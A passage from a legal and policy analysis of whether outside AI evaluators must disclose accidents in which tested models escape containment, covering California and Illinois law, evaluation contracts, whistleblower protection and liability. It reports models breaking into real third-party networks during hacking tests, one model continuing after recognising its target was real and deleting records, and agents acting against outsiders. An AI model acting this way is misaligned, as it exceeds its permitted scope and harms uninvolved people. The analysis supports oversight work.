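It is less certain whether the laws cover an evaluator that tests safeguards. If A has promised in its framework to block requests for help with weapons, and Northgate tries to get past the block, Northgate is testing a system that A needs to comply with state law, so the test could be covered. An attempt to break into A's servers and steal its model weights could be covered for the same reason. However, it is unclear whether a technical test of this kind is an "audit", since neither law defines the word. A firm could perhaps avoid the question by giving A the test results without any opinion on A's compliance.

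| Job | AB 1405 in 2025 | SB 813 in June 2026 | Both laws as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a developer followed its framework | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Try to defeat a developer's safeguards or security | Not covered | Covered if done under a state safety standard | Possibly covered |
| Measure whether a model could help make a weapon | Not covered | Covered if done under a state safety standard | Probably not covered |
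| Let a model attack a simulated network | Not covered | Covered if done under a state safety standard | Almost certainly not covered |

Northgate might still be able to register voluntarily, because AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as anyone who assesses an AI system or model for a third party. It might do so to reassure customers. But the rules on reports, records and industry standards apply to covered audits, so registering would change little about how Northgate ran its hacking tests.

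### Accidents in the auditor's own work

Even a covered audit can go wrong. Suppose Northgate is registered, and A hires it to audit the security measures in A's framework. Northgate uses an AI agent to probe A's defences, and the agent strays onto a dental supplier's network and copies its customer list.

Northgate's report to A would have to describe the audit's results and limitations. If the accident forced Northgate to stop early, it would have to mention the parts it hadn't checked. If it finished the audit, it could describe A's security accurately without mentioning the dental supplier. AB 1405 doesn't require Northgate to tell A, the state or the supplier about the accident.

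AB 1405 comes closest to making an auditor report on itself in its rule on keeping registrations up to date. An auditor that makes a change affecting the accuracy of its published information must tell the agency within 90 days. After its accidents, Irregular promised a better process for documenting how each test is set up. A registered auditor that rewrote its standard operating procedure for that reason would have to send in the new version, but it wouldn't have to explain what had gone wrong with the old one.

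Under SB 813, California could suspend an independent verification organization (IVO) for a lapse in cybersecurity, but the bill doesn't require the IVO to disclose one, even in its annual report. The state would have to learn of a lapse from someone else, and an IVO that expects to lose its designation has a reason to keep quiet.

An employee might report an accident to the agency. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a way for individuals to report misconduct by registered auditors, and it forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who use it. Employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is violating AB 1405, and neither having an accident nor hiding one is a violation. Northgate's engineer would need to argue that the firm had broken another rule, such as the requirement to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones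 exist. It may be hard to show that such standards exist for AI agents that probe networks.

The agency may be able to close some of these gaps itself. Registered auditors must comply with any additional standards of competence or professional conduct that it adopts, and a rule requiring them to report accidents would arguably be a standard of professional conduct. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules would be exempt. The agency could also make prompt reporting a condition of becoming an IVO. It must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027.

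Neither step would cover an unregistered evaluator running a hacking test. Covering these evaluators would require changing the law, either to widen the definition of a covered audit or to give evaluators a separate duty. A separate duty seems better because the aim is only to find out about accidents. Widening the definition would subject every capability test to rules written for compliance work, including signed reports with suggested remedies.

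AB 1405 as enacted doesn't forbid auditors to disclose confidential information, either. Earlier versions would have done so except in certain circumstances, but legislators dropped that provision. Whether Northgate could tell the dental supplier would therefore depend mostly on its contract with A.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois now requires the audit itself, which BSA thought should come first. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must have an outside firm audit their internal controls every year. The law's fines apply to developers, so an auditor that did poor work or had an accident would be more likely to face consequences from its client than from the state.

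The audit might still uncover an evaluator's accident. Because the audit extends to the developer's contractors, the auditor could ask A whether any of Northgate's tests had gone beyond their limits and request the records. But if Northgate had not told A about the break-in, the auditor would have to ask Northgate directly, and Northgate would have no statutory duty to reply.

An annual audit is also slow. If Northgate had an accident in May and the auditor arrived the following January, the dental supplier would have gone eight months without changing its password. The prospect of an audit may matter more than the audit itself, because a developer that expects an auditor every year has a reason to look through its files. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation, but this is weak evidence because it is only one case and Anthropic had invited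 METR in.

It isn't clear whether someone who carries out the Illinois audit will also have to register in California. "State law" in AB 1405 presumably means California law, because auditors have to list the California laws they audit under. But the two states require similar frameworks, so a developer will probably want a single audit to cover both, and that audit would count in California. An auditor could respond by citing a clause under which AB 1405 cannot "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits under other statutes that begin to operate before its own effective dates. The Illinois requirement starts a year before the California ban, but the clause doesn't specify whether it covers other states' statutes.

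### What California's November report recommends

Newsom's executive order also asked the agency for ideas on strengthening the state's AI laws. The agency was to consider some that would give IVOs a much larger role, including placing them inside developers' labs to conduct regular audits and evaluations, and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file.

If an evaluator ran its tests inside the lab, on the developer's computers, the developer would have the logs and could learn about an accident without relying on the evaluator. OpenAI and Meta, which heard about their incidents from Irregular, might have found them sooner this way. But the evaluator would lose some independence, since the developer would control the network as well as the model.

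The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, summarises its proposals. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The press release cites, as a reason for acting, dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

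These proposals would largely remove the distinction that keeps evaluators outside the September laws. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, carry out ongoing assessments and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency. An organisation would need a licence to test models for this purpose. The state could revoke the licence if the organisation lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

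Sending findings straight to regulators would be the biggest change for evaluators. At present, Northgate reports to A, and the state learns what A chooses or is required to pass on. But a finding normally means a conclusion about the model. If the model broke into a dental supplier during a test, Northgate should probably report the break-in, because it shows how the model behaves. Northgate might not think to report that it had left the connection open. If Northgate discovered the open connection before any model used it, there might be no finding at all, even though developers that had already tested models on that network would need to know.

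The report also recommends wider reporting of safety incidents and a 48-hour deadline for critical ones, instead of California's current 15 days. If the break-in in the earlier example qualified under a new definition, A would have to report it by 14 July instead of 27 July. Those 13 days are a small gain compared with the eight weeks in which only Northgate knew. If Northgate, which noticed the break-in on 17 May, also had a 48-hour deadline, it would have had to report the break-in by 19 May.

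The published summaries don't mention such a deadline. The Governor of California's account lists the proposal on incident reporting alongside requirements for companies to be able to shut down their models. CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include a duty for evaluators to report their own accidents. Legislators could still make this duty a condition of the licence, which would be simpler than defining a new group of regulated firms.

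Two other recommendations could make it easier for an evaluator to come forward. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. A developer then couldn't punish Northgate for unwelcome findings by hiring a competitor, at least for the assigned work, and the state could require Northgate to disclose accidents. The report also recommends extending California's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. If "contractors" includes companies, the change might stop A from dropping Northgate for going to the authorities. If the term covers only individuals, the change would protect a freelance tester but not Northgate.

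CalMatters reports that a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This would make each assessment more expensive. Small evaluators might also struggle to qualify for a licence, leaving developers with fewer firms to choose from. If the remaining firms had to test models at every stage of development, they could face the same time pressure that Irregular blamed for its mistakes.

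The recommendations are not law and need the legislature's approval. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December 2026, when members can start introducing bills. He is optimistic, noting that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. CalMatters reports that Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but that phrase does not specify who would report.

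Evaluators are unlikely to face a federal duty before then. California's governor describes the federal approach as mainly voluntary, and developers' voluntary promises don't bind the firms that test their models. Congress could pass a law overriding California's rules, but Wiblin has heard that it almost certainly won't during the rest of the current session. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk.

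In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A framework that Anthropic published at the same time would generally let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer's risk report or its conduct during the review, but would require them to agree not to "copy, retain, or disclose" confidential information. The ban on disclosure could discourage an evaluator from explaining an accident that involved an unreleased model. The ban on retention could be worse, because the evaluator might have to delete the logs showing whose systems the model had entered.

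## What evaluation contracts require, and what they keep secret

An evaluator with no statutory duty to report can still take one on by contract. If Northgate promises developer A that it will report any accident within 48 hours, failing to do so is a breach, and developer A can end the work or sue for its losses. The same contract can forbid Northgate to tell anyone else. A typical confidentiality clause covers everything the evaluator learns through the work, which would include what developer A's model did on someone else's network.

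Confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures that the law compels. In many industries, this exception lets a supplier give information to a regulator against its client's wishes. It is of little use to an AI evaluator, because none of the frontier safety laws compels an evaluator to report an accident.

### What is known about the real terms

Neither Irregular nor any of the four developers has published the agreement behind the 2026 tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular had to notify its clients, whether it needed their permission to speak, or who pays for the damage. METR's agreements aren't public either. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on its agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the Frontier Risk Report, but didn't give the terms.

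The parties' descriptions of their contracts mostly concern who controls publication. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in 2025. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said these removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were looser, since the four developers could redact non-public facts but not veto the text. METR sent them a draft for comment a week before publication.

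SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, has published its general terms in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. Developers see its reports first and can point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

These terms let an evaluator publish negative findings about a model. They might not let it publish damaging information about itself when a client's unreleased model was involved, because the developer could consider the test's existence confidential.

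METR (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model can see its output or know which developer it belongs to. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a denial can reveal information too. In its August security update, METR put a developer's internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, along with the model's architecture and training.

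Developers might not share unreleased models without precautions like these. But at Northgate, the same rules would stop the engineer who noticed A's break-in from discussing it with the colleague who tests B's models on the same network. METR's policy lets information about METR's own infrastructure circulate more widely among staff. Under a similar rule, the engineer could report an open connection without mentioning whose model went through it.

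### What evaluators have asked for

Evaluators have tried to agree on better terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and lists questions for evaluators to answer publicly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such answer. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five and, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio was therefore free to publish that a developer had fallen short of the agreed terms, but it handled the short testing period by narrowing its tests.

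SecureBio describes parts of AEF-1 that cover access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and sensitive information, but none that requires reporting an accident. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps even in the conflict-of-interest rules. One AEF-1 question, for instance, is whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time, so someone with a job offer from the developer could answer no. He also argues that AEF-1 can't address the developer's power to withhold future access. This matters most for accidents, because an evaluator could follow every rule in the standard and still lose a client by admitting a mistake.

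The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated 18 September, the day Google confirmed its incidents. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The letter is about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to that of its senior staff. It asks developers to:

- limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements
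- let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, with only temporary redactions to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security
- let evaluators speak directly to the company's board
- protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and fund them in a way that continues after unflattering findings.

The signatories also want embedded evaluators to assess "any significant incidents of real-world harm", but they seem to mean incidents at the developers. None of the conditions would require an evaluator to disclose its own accidents, though narrower non-disclosure agreements would make disclosure easier and secure funding would remove one reason to stay silent. But Irregular supplied its own test environment and wasn't embedded with its clients, so its contracts might have stayed the same even if every developer had accepted the letter's conditions.

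Developers don't yet follow all of these conditions. One condition in the letter is that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. NPR notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

A later appeal dealt with testers' accidents more directly. On 13 October, about 400 scientists called on organisations that develop or test models capable of hacking to adopt strict containment standards immediately, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also want an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Until governments act on the appeal, an evaluator's duty to disclose an accident will depend mainly on its contracts.

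### The clauses that matter after an accident

#### Notice within a fixed time

If the contract doesn't set a deadline for reporting accidents, A might still argue that Northgate's general duty to work with reasonable care includes disclosing them. But there would be no date after which failing to report an accident was clearly a breach.

The definition of an accident matters as much as the deadline. If the clause covers only security incidents that affect the client, Northgate could argue that it doesn't apply, because the model broke into a dental supplier rather than A. A better clause would cover any contact the test plan didn't allow between the evaluation environment and an outside system, whether or not it caused harm. It would also require Northgate to check its logs for such contact, because a deadline that starts on discovery won't start until someone reads them.

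Irregular told OpenAI about its incident within two days of hearing from Anthropic, but neither Irregular nor OpenAI has said whether their contract required this. In August, OpenAI promised to set up clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents in third-party tests.

A developer has one reason to avoid such a clause, since hearing about an incident can trigger the developer's own reporting deadline. Most developers would probably still want to know, if only to stop the test.

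#### Preservation of logs

If a contract doesn't require Northgate to keep its logs, Northgate might delete them after a few weeks to save money, or because another clause requires it to delete the client's data when the project ends. A one-year requirement would allow for a discovery as late as Anthropic's, but 90 days would be too short.

Stored logs are also a security risk because they can contain an unreleased model's reasoning and any data the model stole. METR learned of its exposed database in May only when an independent security researcher reported the flaw. Northgate could reduce the risk by searching its logs for unauthorised contact soon after each test, then locking away an encrypted copy.

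#### The client's right to inspect

A client with a right to inspect can check the network for open connections before a test and read the logs afterwards. Without that right, it has to rely on the evaluator's account, as OpenAI did when it described the damage from its incident.

Evaluators have good reasons to limit inspection. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks private and withholds the solutions to others, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass. Other clients' logs should also stay private. A reasonable inspection clause would cover the network's settings and the logs of the client's own runs, with the answers removed.

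#### Permission to warn other clients

Northgate's contract with A could specify that a fault in Northgate's own environment is not A's confidential information. Northgate could then tell B and C, without mentioning A or its model, that the network had been open between certain dates and that they should check their records. Otherwise, Northgate might have to choose between breaking its contract with A and leaving B and C exposed to a fault they share.

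Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers but said less in public. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website already listed Google as a customer in August. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that, according to Google, Irregular informed it of the incident in late July. But Irregular didn't publicly connect Google with the fault until Google confirmed it in September, perhaps because their contract forbade it.

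Developers can reasonably ask for strict confidentiality, because an evaluator may have ties to a competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI would want to control what Goodfire passes on. But a warning limited to the evaluator's own mistake would reveal little about OpenAI.

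A could also warn its competitors itself. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, describes a voluntary information-sharing agreement that leading AI companies run through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. This would work only if A knew about the accident and was willing to discuss it with its competitors.

#### Permission to warn the injured party

If Northgate needs A's consent to contact the dental supplier, A might refuse or take weeks to decide. Even if both companies are free to call, each may assume that the other will. The contract could make Northgate responsible for telling the supplier, since it knows what happened on its network, and require A to do so if Northgate hasn't within a day. The message could leave out how A's model works, because the supplier only needs to know when someone entered its systems, which password they used and what they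 copied.

#### Permission to report to a regulator

An evaluator without this permission risks a lawsuit if it uses a state's public reporting channel. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that non-disclosure agreements can stop evaluators from taking their concerns to a regulator or the public, even when many lives are at imminent risk. This may be a little too pessimistic, because a court could refuse to enforce an agreement that concealed a crime or a serious danger. But Northgate would have to break the agreement before finding out whether a court would enforce it.

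#### Indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If Northgate has promised to cover everything A loses because of an accident, admitting the accident could bankrupt Northgate, so the indemnity gives it a strong motive to hide what happened. Without an indemnity, the cost of an admission would depend on the courts, so Northgate can't predict it.

A clause designed to encourage disclosure would have A cover Northgate's liability to outsiders as long as Northgate reported the accident on time and did not deliberately hide anything. But Northgate might be less careful if it knew that A would pay. To discourage this, the clause could make Northgate bear a fixed share of the cost, large enough to matter but too small to put it out of business.

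### How a published framework can strengthen a contract

No state can fine Northgate merely for breaking its contract with A, but a state can fine A for breaking a promise in its framework. If A makes promises there about its evaluators, it has a reason to put matching terms in their contracts. These would be flow-down clauses, which pass a regulated company's legal duty on to its supplier, though in this case the duty would start as A's own promise.

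A's obligations depend on how it words the promise. If A promises to *require* its evaluators to report accidents within 48 hours, it complies by putting that clause in the contract, even if Northgate ignores it. If A promises that its evaluators *will* report within 48 hours, Northgate's failure to report could put A in breach, which gives A a reason to inspect the network and read the logs. Developers will prefer the first wording because they don't control their evaluators. A sensible compromise is for A to promise to require the clause, check each year that evaluators are following it, and stop using any that aren't.

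From 2028 in Illinois, an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework could ask to see the developer's evaluation contract. METR explains that developers can make auditors sign confidentiality agreements and restrict what they copy. The public will see a summary and a redacted report, so it might learn only the outline of a broken promise about evaluators, though an outside auditor would have checked for one.

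This indirect route has two weaknesses. The promise is voluntary, and the developer can change its mind. OpenAI announced its plans for incident notification in a blog post. If it drops them, California can't fine it for failing to follow its framework unless the plans are also in that framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main published safety policy, in February 2026 and four more versions since. But SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so A couldn't quietly remove a promise about evaluators.

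The European Union could create a more uniform requirement. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. If the AI Office counted incident notice and log preservation among those qualifications, developers that follow the Code would have a reason to choose evaluators that accept those terms, and evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate for them in each contract.

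### Who can enforce the terms

If A negotiated a notice clause, A can also waive it. Suppose Northgate reports the break-in after eight weeks instead of two days. A can accept an apology and carry on, and nobody else needs to know there was a deadline. A may well prefer this to a lawsuit, which would publicise the accident.

The dental supplier can't enforce the clause in A's place. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that outsider, and a clause requiring notice to A is meant to benefit A. The contract could give injured parties rights of their own, but a supplier that hasn't noticed the break-in and has never heard of Northgate wouldn't know to use them.

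B is in a better position because it has its own contract with Northgate. If that contract requires notice of any fault in the shared network, B can sue if Northgate gives none. Northgate would then have to warn B about an event that A's contract might require it to keep secret. It can avoid the conflict only if A's contract also permits the warning, so developers would ideally all accept the same wording. That wording would fit naturally in AEF-1 or in the white paper on safe cyber evaluations that Irregular is preparing, to which OpenAI has said it looks forward to contributing.

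Evaluators may struggle to get such terms on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Developers have reason to agree to notice and inspection, which help them manage their own risk. They gain much less from letting an evaluator warn competitors, victims or regulators. If the two parties negotiate alone, their contract will probably require Northgate to tell A everything and to get A's permission before telling anyone else.

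### Whistleblower law for evaluators and their staff

Whistleblower laws sometimes override a contract's secrecy terms. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop their "covered employees" from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that this excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors.

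Legislators apparently chose to leave evaluators out of SB 53's whistleblower protections. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protection for third-party evaluation organisations from the bill "at the last minute", but do not explain why.

Some individual testers may have protection anyway. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors. They don't set out the argument, but it could rest on California's broad definition of an employee. The state's Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rules, generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A freelance tester who sits in A's office and follows A's instructions might therefore legally be A's employee, whatever the contract says. Northgate couldn't use this argument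 because it is a company with its own staff and network. The November proposal to extend protection to contractors would help Northgate only if "contractors" includes firms.

Northgate's engineer has some protection against retaliation by Northgate, including under California's general whistleblower law. Luskin adds that the state's courts let employees sue when a company fires them for reasons that violate public policy, and that these claims don't have to meet SB 53's demanding definitions. Neither rule would stop A from ending its contract with Northgate.

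Illinois goes further than California in one respect. METR explains that SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press. But it covers only violations, and SB 315 doesn't require Northgate to report an accident, so an engineer who revealed that Northgate hadn't reported one would not be disclosing a violation of the act.

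The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is broader. It covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers, as well as a company's own employees. It can also protect the firm that a whistleblower works for, and it treats cancelling a service contract early as retaliation. So if Northgate's engineer reported a breach by A to the authorities, A might break the law by dropping Northgate in response. A confidentiality clause wouldn't remove this protection, because the Directive doesn't allow contracts to waive it.

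However, the report has to concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields the Directive covers. These include data protection and network security, so the theft of the dental supplier's customer list might qualify if the list contained personal data about people in the EU. An open connection that no model had used would be harder to fit into one of these fields. Protection also depends on the national laws that put the Directive into effect, and a tester in California working for a Californian developer probably couldn't rely on them.

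## Who could be sued or prosecuted when a test goes wrong

An evaluator that the frontier safety laws don't bind still has to obey the laws that apply to every business. The dental supplier whose customer list a model copied during Northgate's test could sue for its losses. A prosecutor could ask whether the break-in was a crime, and privacy law might require somebody to notify the people on the list. None of these rules depends on who trained the model, so they can apply to Northgate as well as to developer A. But legislators and courts developed them with human hackers and careless companies in mind, so they fit an accidental break-in by a model awkwardly.

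### A negligence claim against the evaluator

The supplier would most naturally sue Northgate for negligence. It would have to prove that Northgate owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The rules vary between US states, and California's are the most relevant because so many developers are based there.

In California, people and companies have a duty by default to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, including strangers. Northgate told a model to break into computers, so Northgate could foresee that a wrong setting might let the model break into someone else's. Northgate might argue that it worked only for A and had never heard of the supplier, but a ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott suggests that this defense could fail. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,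 a federal judge found that Marriott's IT provider, Accenture, owed Marriott's customers its own duty to prevent a breach. A significant factor was Accenture's close involvement in running the compromised security systems.

Northgate was at least as involved in running its own test network as Accenture was in running Marriott's. The comparison isn't exact because Marriott's customers had trusted Marriott with their data, while the supplier had no dealings with Northgate or A. But Northgate set the intruder to work, whereas Accenture only failed to keep one out, and courts are generally more willing to find a duty when the defendant created the danger.

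A court would decide whether Northgate breached its duty by comparing its conduct with that of a reasonably careful evaluator. The industry has no settled containment standard, but the supplier could argue that any careful tester checks whether a supposedly closed network is closed. A claimant against Irregular could also quote its chief executive, Dan Lahav, who publicly admitted that the firm's controls were wrongly set up. The time pressure he mentioned is a weak excuse, since a firm can refuse work it has no time to do safely.

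Breach would be harder to prove if the evaluator had connected the network to the internet on purpose. Lahav and the UK AI Security Institute both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A court would then have to judge the limits the evaluator set and how closely it monitored the test.

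Causation looks fairly simple, because the model could not have reached the supplier without the open connection. Northgate might argue that the model chose its own target, but a model is not a legal person, and Northgate had asked it to hack. The supplier's weak password would probably only reduce the damages it could recover.

It may be harder to prove which developer's model did the damage. Irregular said that different models had targeted the same real domain. Suppose models from A and B both entered the supplier's system, and the supplier can't tell which one copied the list. California has a rule for this from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a shot injured his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. If A and B had both been careless, the supplier could ask a court to apply the same rule to them.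 It wouldn't need the rule for a claim against Northgate, since both models came through Northgate's network.

The supplier's biggest problem is that its losses would probably be purely financial: an investigator's fee, staff time and some lost sales. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally don't compensate such losses in negligence unless the claimant also suffered an injury or damage to its property. The rule exists because one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied it to a gas leak near Los Angeles, rejecting claims from local businesses that had lost income when residents moved away.

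A claimant can avoid the rule by showing damage to property. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at one of the organisations it targeted. That organisation could argue that it lost property, although courts disagree about whether data counts. The dental supplier would have a weaker argument because the model only copied its list.

A claimant can also try to show a special relationship with the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a builder hired by a landlord was slow to renovate a restaurant's premises. The court let the restaurant sue the builder for lost income, partly because the work was meant to affect the restaurant. Northgate never meant its test to affect the supplier. Courts have sometimes let data breach victims' claims proceed despite the economic loss rule, but the supplier could well lose even if Northgate had obviously been careless.

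### A claim against the developer, and how to divide the fault

A company usually isn't liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, so the supplier would do better to prove that A was careless itself. It may have hired Northgate without asking how it isolated its tests, or switched off the model's safeguards without checking that the network was closed. Anthropic wrote the prompt for the tests that went wrong and set no limits on where its models could look for the flag, and a claimant would probably rely on both facts.

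A client can also be liable for a contractor's carelessness under an exception for dangerous work, which covers jobs such as demolition that pose a special risk to other people unless someone takes precautions. Instructing a model to hack when it has no safeguards seems a reasonable candidate for this exception, but the argument is untested.

Northgate could try to shift the blame to A. IAPP describes a product liability defence for vendors whose product was defective because of the client's specifications, and advises vendors to record exactly what the client asked for. If A had asked for internet access, Northgate would want a written record of the request. Irregular and its clients may never have fully agreed on procedures, so there may be no document that settles who was responsible.

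California lets a court divide fault by percentage. Suppose the supplier has $200,000 in financial losses and the court allows it to recover for them, but assigns 60% of the fault to Northgate, 30% to A and 10% to the supplier for its weak password. The supplier can then recover $180,000. Because the loss is financial, the supplier can collect the full $180,000 from either Northgate or A. If A pays, it can ask Northgate for $120,000, unless their contract divides the cost differently. If Northgate is bankrupt, A bears Northgate's share as well as its own.

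This gives the supplier a reason to sue A, which has more money than Northgate but was less at fault. It also gives A a reason to check that Northgate can contain its tests and pay for an accident.

### Whether an accidental break-in is a computer crime

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. The model entered the supplier's computer without permission, but Northgate and A meant it to enter only Northgate's machines. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this part of the Act, and a Senate committee explained that it didn't want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files. On that reading, neither company committed the offence.

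The case is slightly more complicated when a made-up company name matches a real one. If Northgate tells the model to attack a web address that turns out to be real, it has directed the model at the computer the model entered. But Northgate believed it had invented the address, and an honest mistake of fact usually defeats a charge that requires intent.

The Morris worm is the best-known case of a program that did more than its author expected. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. Northgate did not intend to enter any computers without permission.

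Gross carelessness wouldn't be enough either. The Act has a separate offence for recklessly causing damage, but it applies only if the offender intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under the Act, generally if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, but they have to prove the same intent.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. Its basic offence is making a computer do something to get access to a program or data, while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offender doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, but Northgate intended only access that it was entitled to authorise. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, but they too must know that their actions are unauthorised.

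The model's own reasoning probably doesn't change this. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. If an employee had done that, prosecutors could often attribute the employee's intent to the employer. No established rule attributes a model's reasoning to the company running it, and a court would first have to decide whether a model can intend anything in the legal sense.

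The companies face more legal risk once a person knows what is happening. If Northgate's engineer sees that the model is inside a real company's network and lets it continue, the access is no longer accidental. Northgate would also face more risk if it discovered the open connection and then ran B's test without closing it.

Repeated tests raise a harder question about intent, because the law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. If an evaluator knew that rate and ran the same test another 100 times, the chance of at least one more such action would be above 99.9%, assuming the runs were independent. A prosecutor could argue that the evaluator intended that result. Courts may hesitate to infer intent from statistics, and the institute contained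 the activity after detecting it, but an evaluator that knows about one accident has much more reason to worry about liability for the next.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a useful comparison because the lawsuit over it alleges knowledge. LASST, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. It argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST relies partly on California's anti-hacking law, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports. It also alleges that OpenAI switched off the classifiers that restrict harmful hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully.

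If a court accepts that this amounts to knowing access, developers and evaluators who ignore signs of an escape could face similar claims. That argument would be weaker against a firm like Irregular, since no published account suggests that anyone there noticed the break-ins before July.

LASST is suing even though Hugging Face, the victim, isn't involved in the case. It argues that it has the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law because it spent its own staff time and resources responding to the incident. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association. An organisation that learns of an accident at an evaluator could try the same approach even if the victim didn't want to sue.

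### Who must give notice of a data breach

Data-breach laws mostly make the organisation that held the stolen information responsible for notifying the people it belonged to. In the Northgate case, that organisation is the dental supplier.

California requires a business that owns personal data to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. The law covers only certain data, such as a name combined with a bank login, a social security number or medical information. A list of dentists' names and phone numbers wouldn't count unless it also included passwords for the supplier's online shop. If the breach affected more than 500 residents, the supplier would also have to inform the Attorney General.

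A business that maintains data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Northgate may now have the customer list in its logs, so it arguably maintains the supplier's data. But the theft happened on the supplier's system, before Northgate had a copy. The duty would more clearly apply if someone later broke into Northgate and stole the logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so it would cover a list of dentists' names and phone numbers. The supplier would normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the people on the list. The UK has nearly the same rules.

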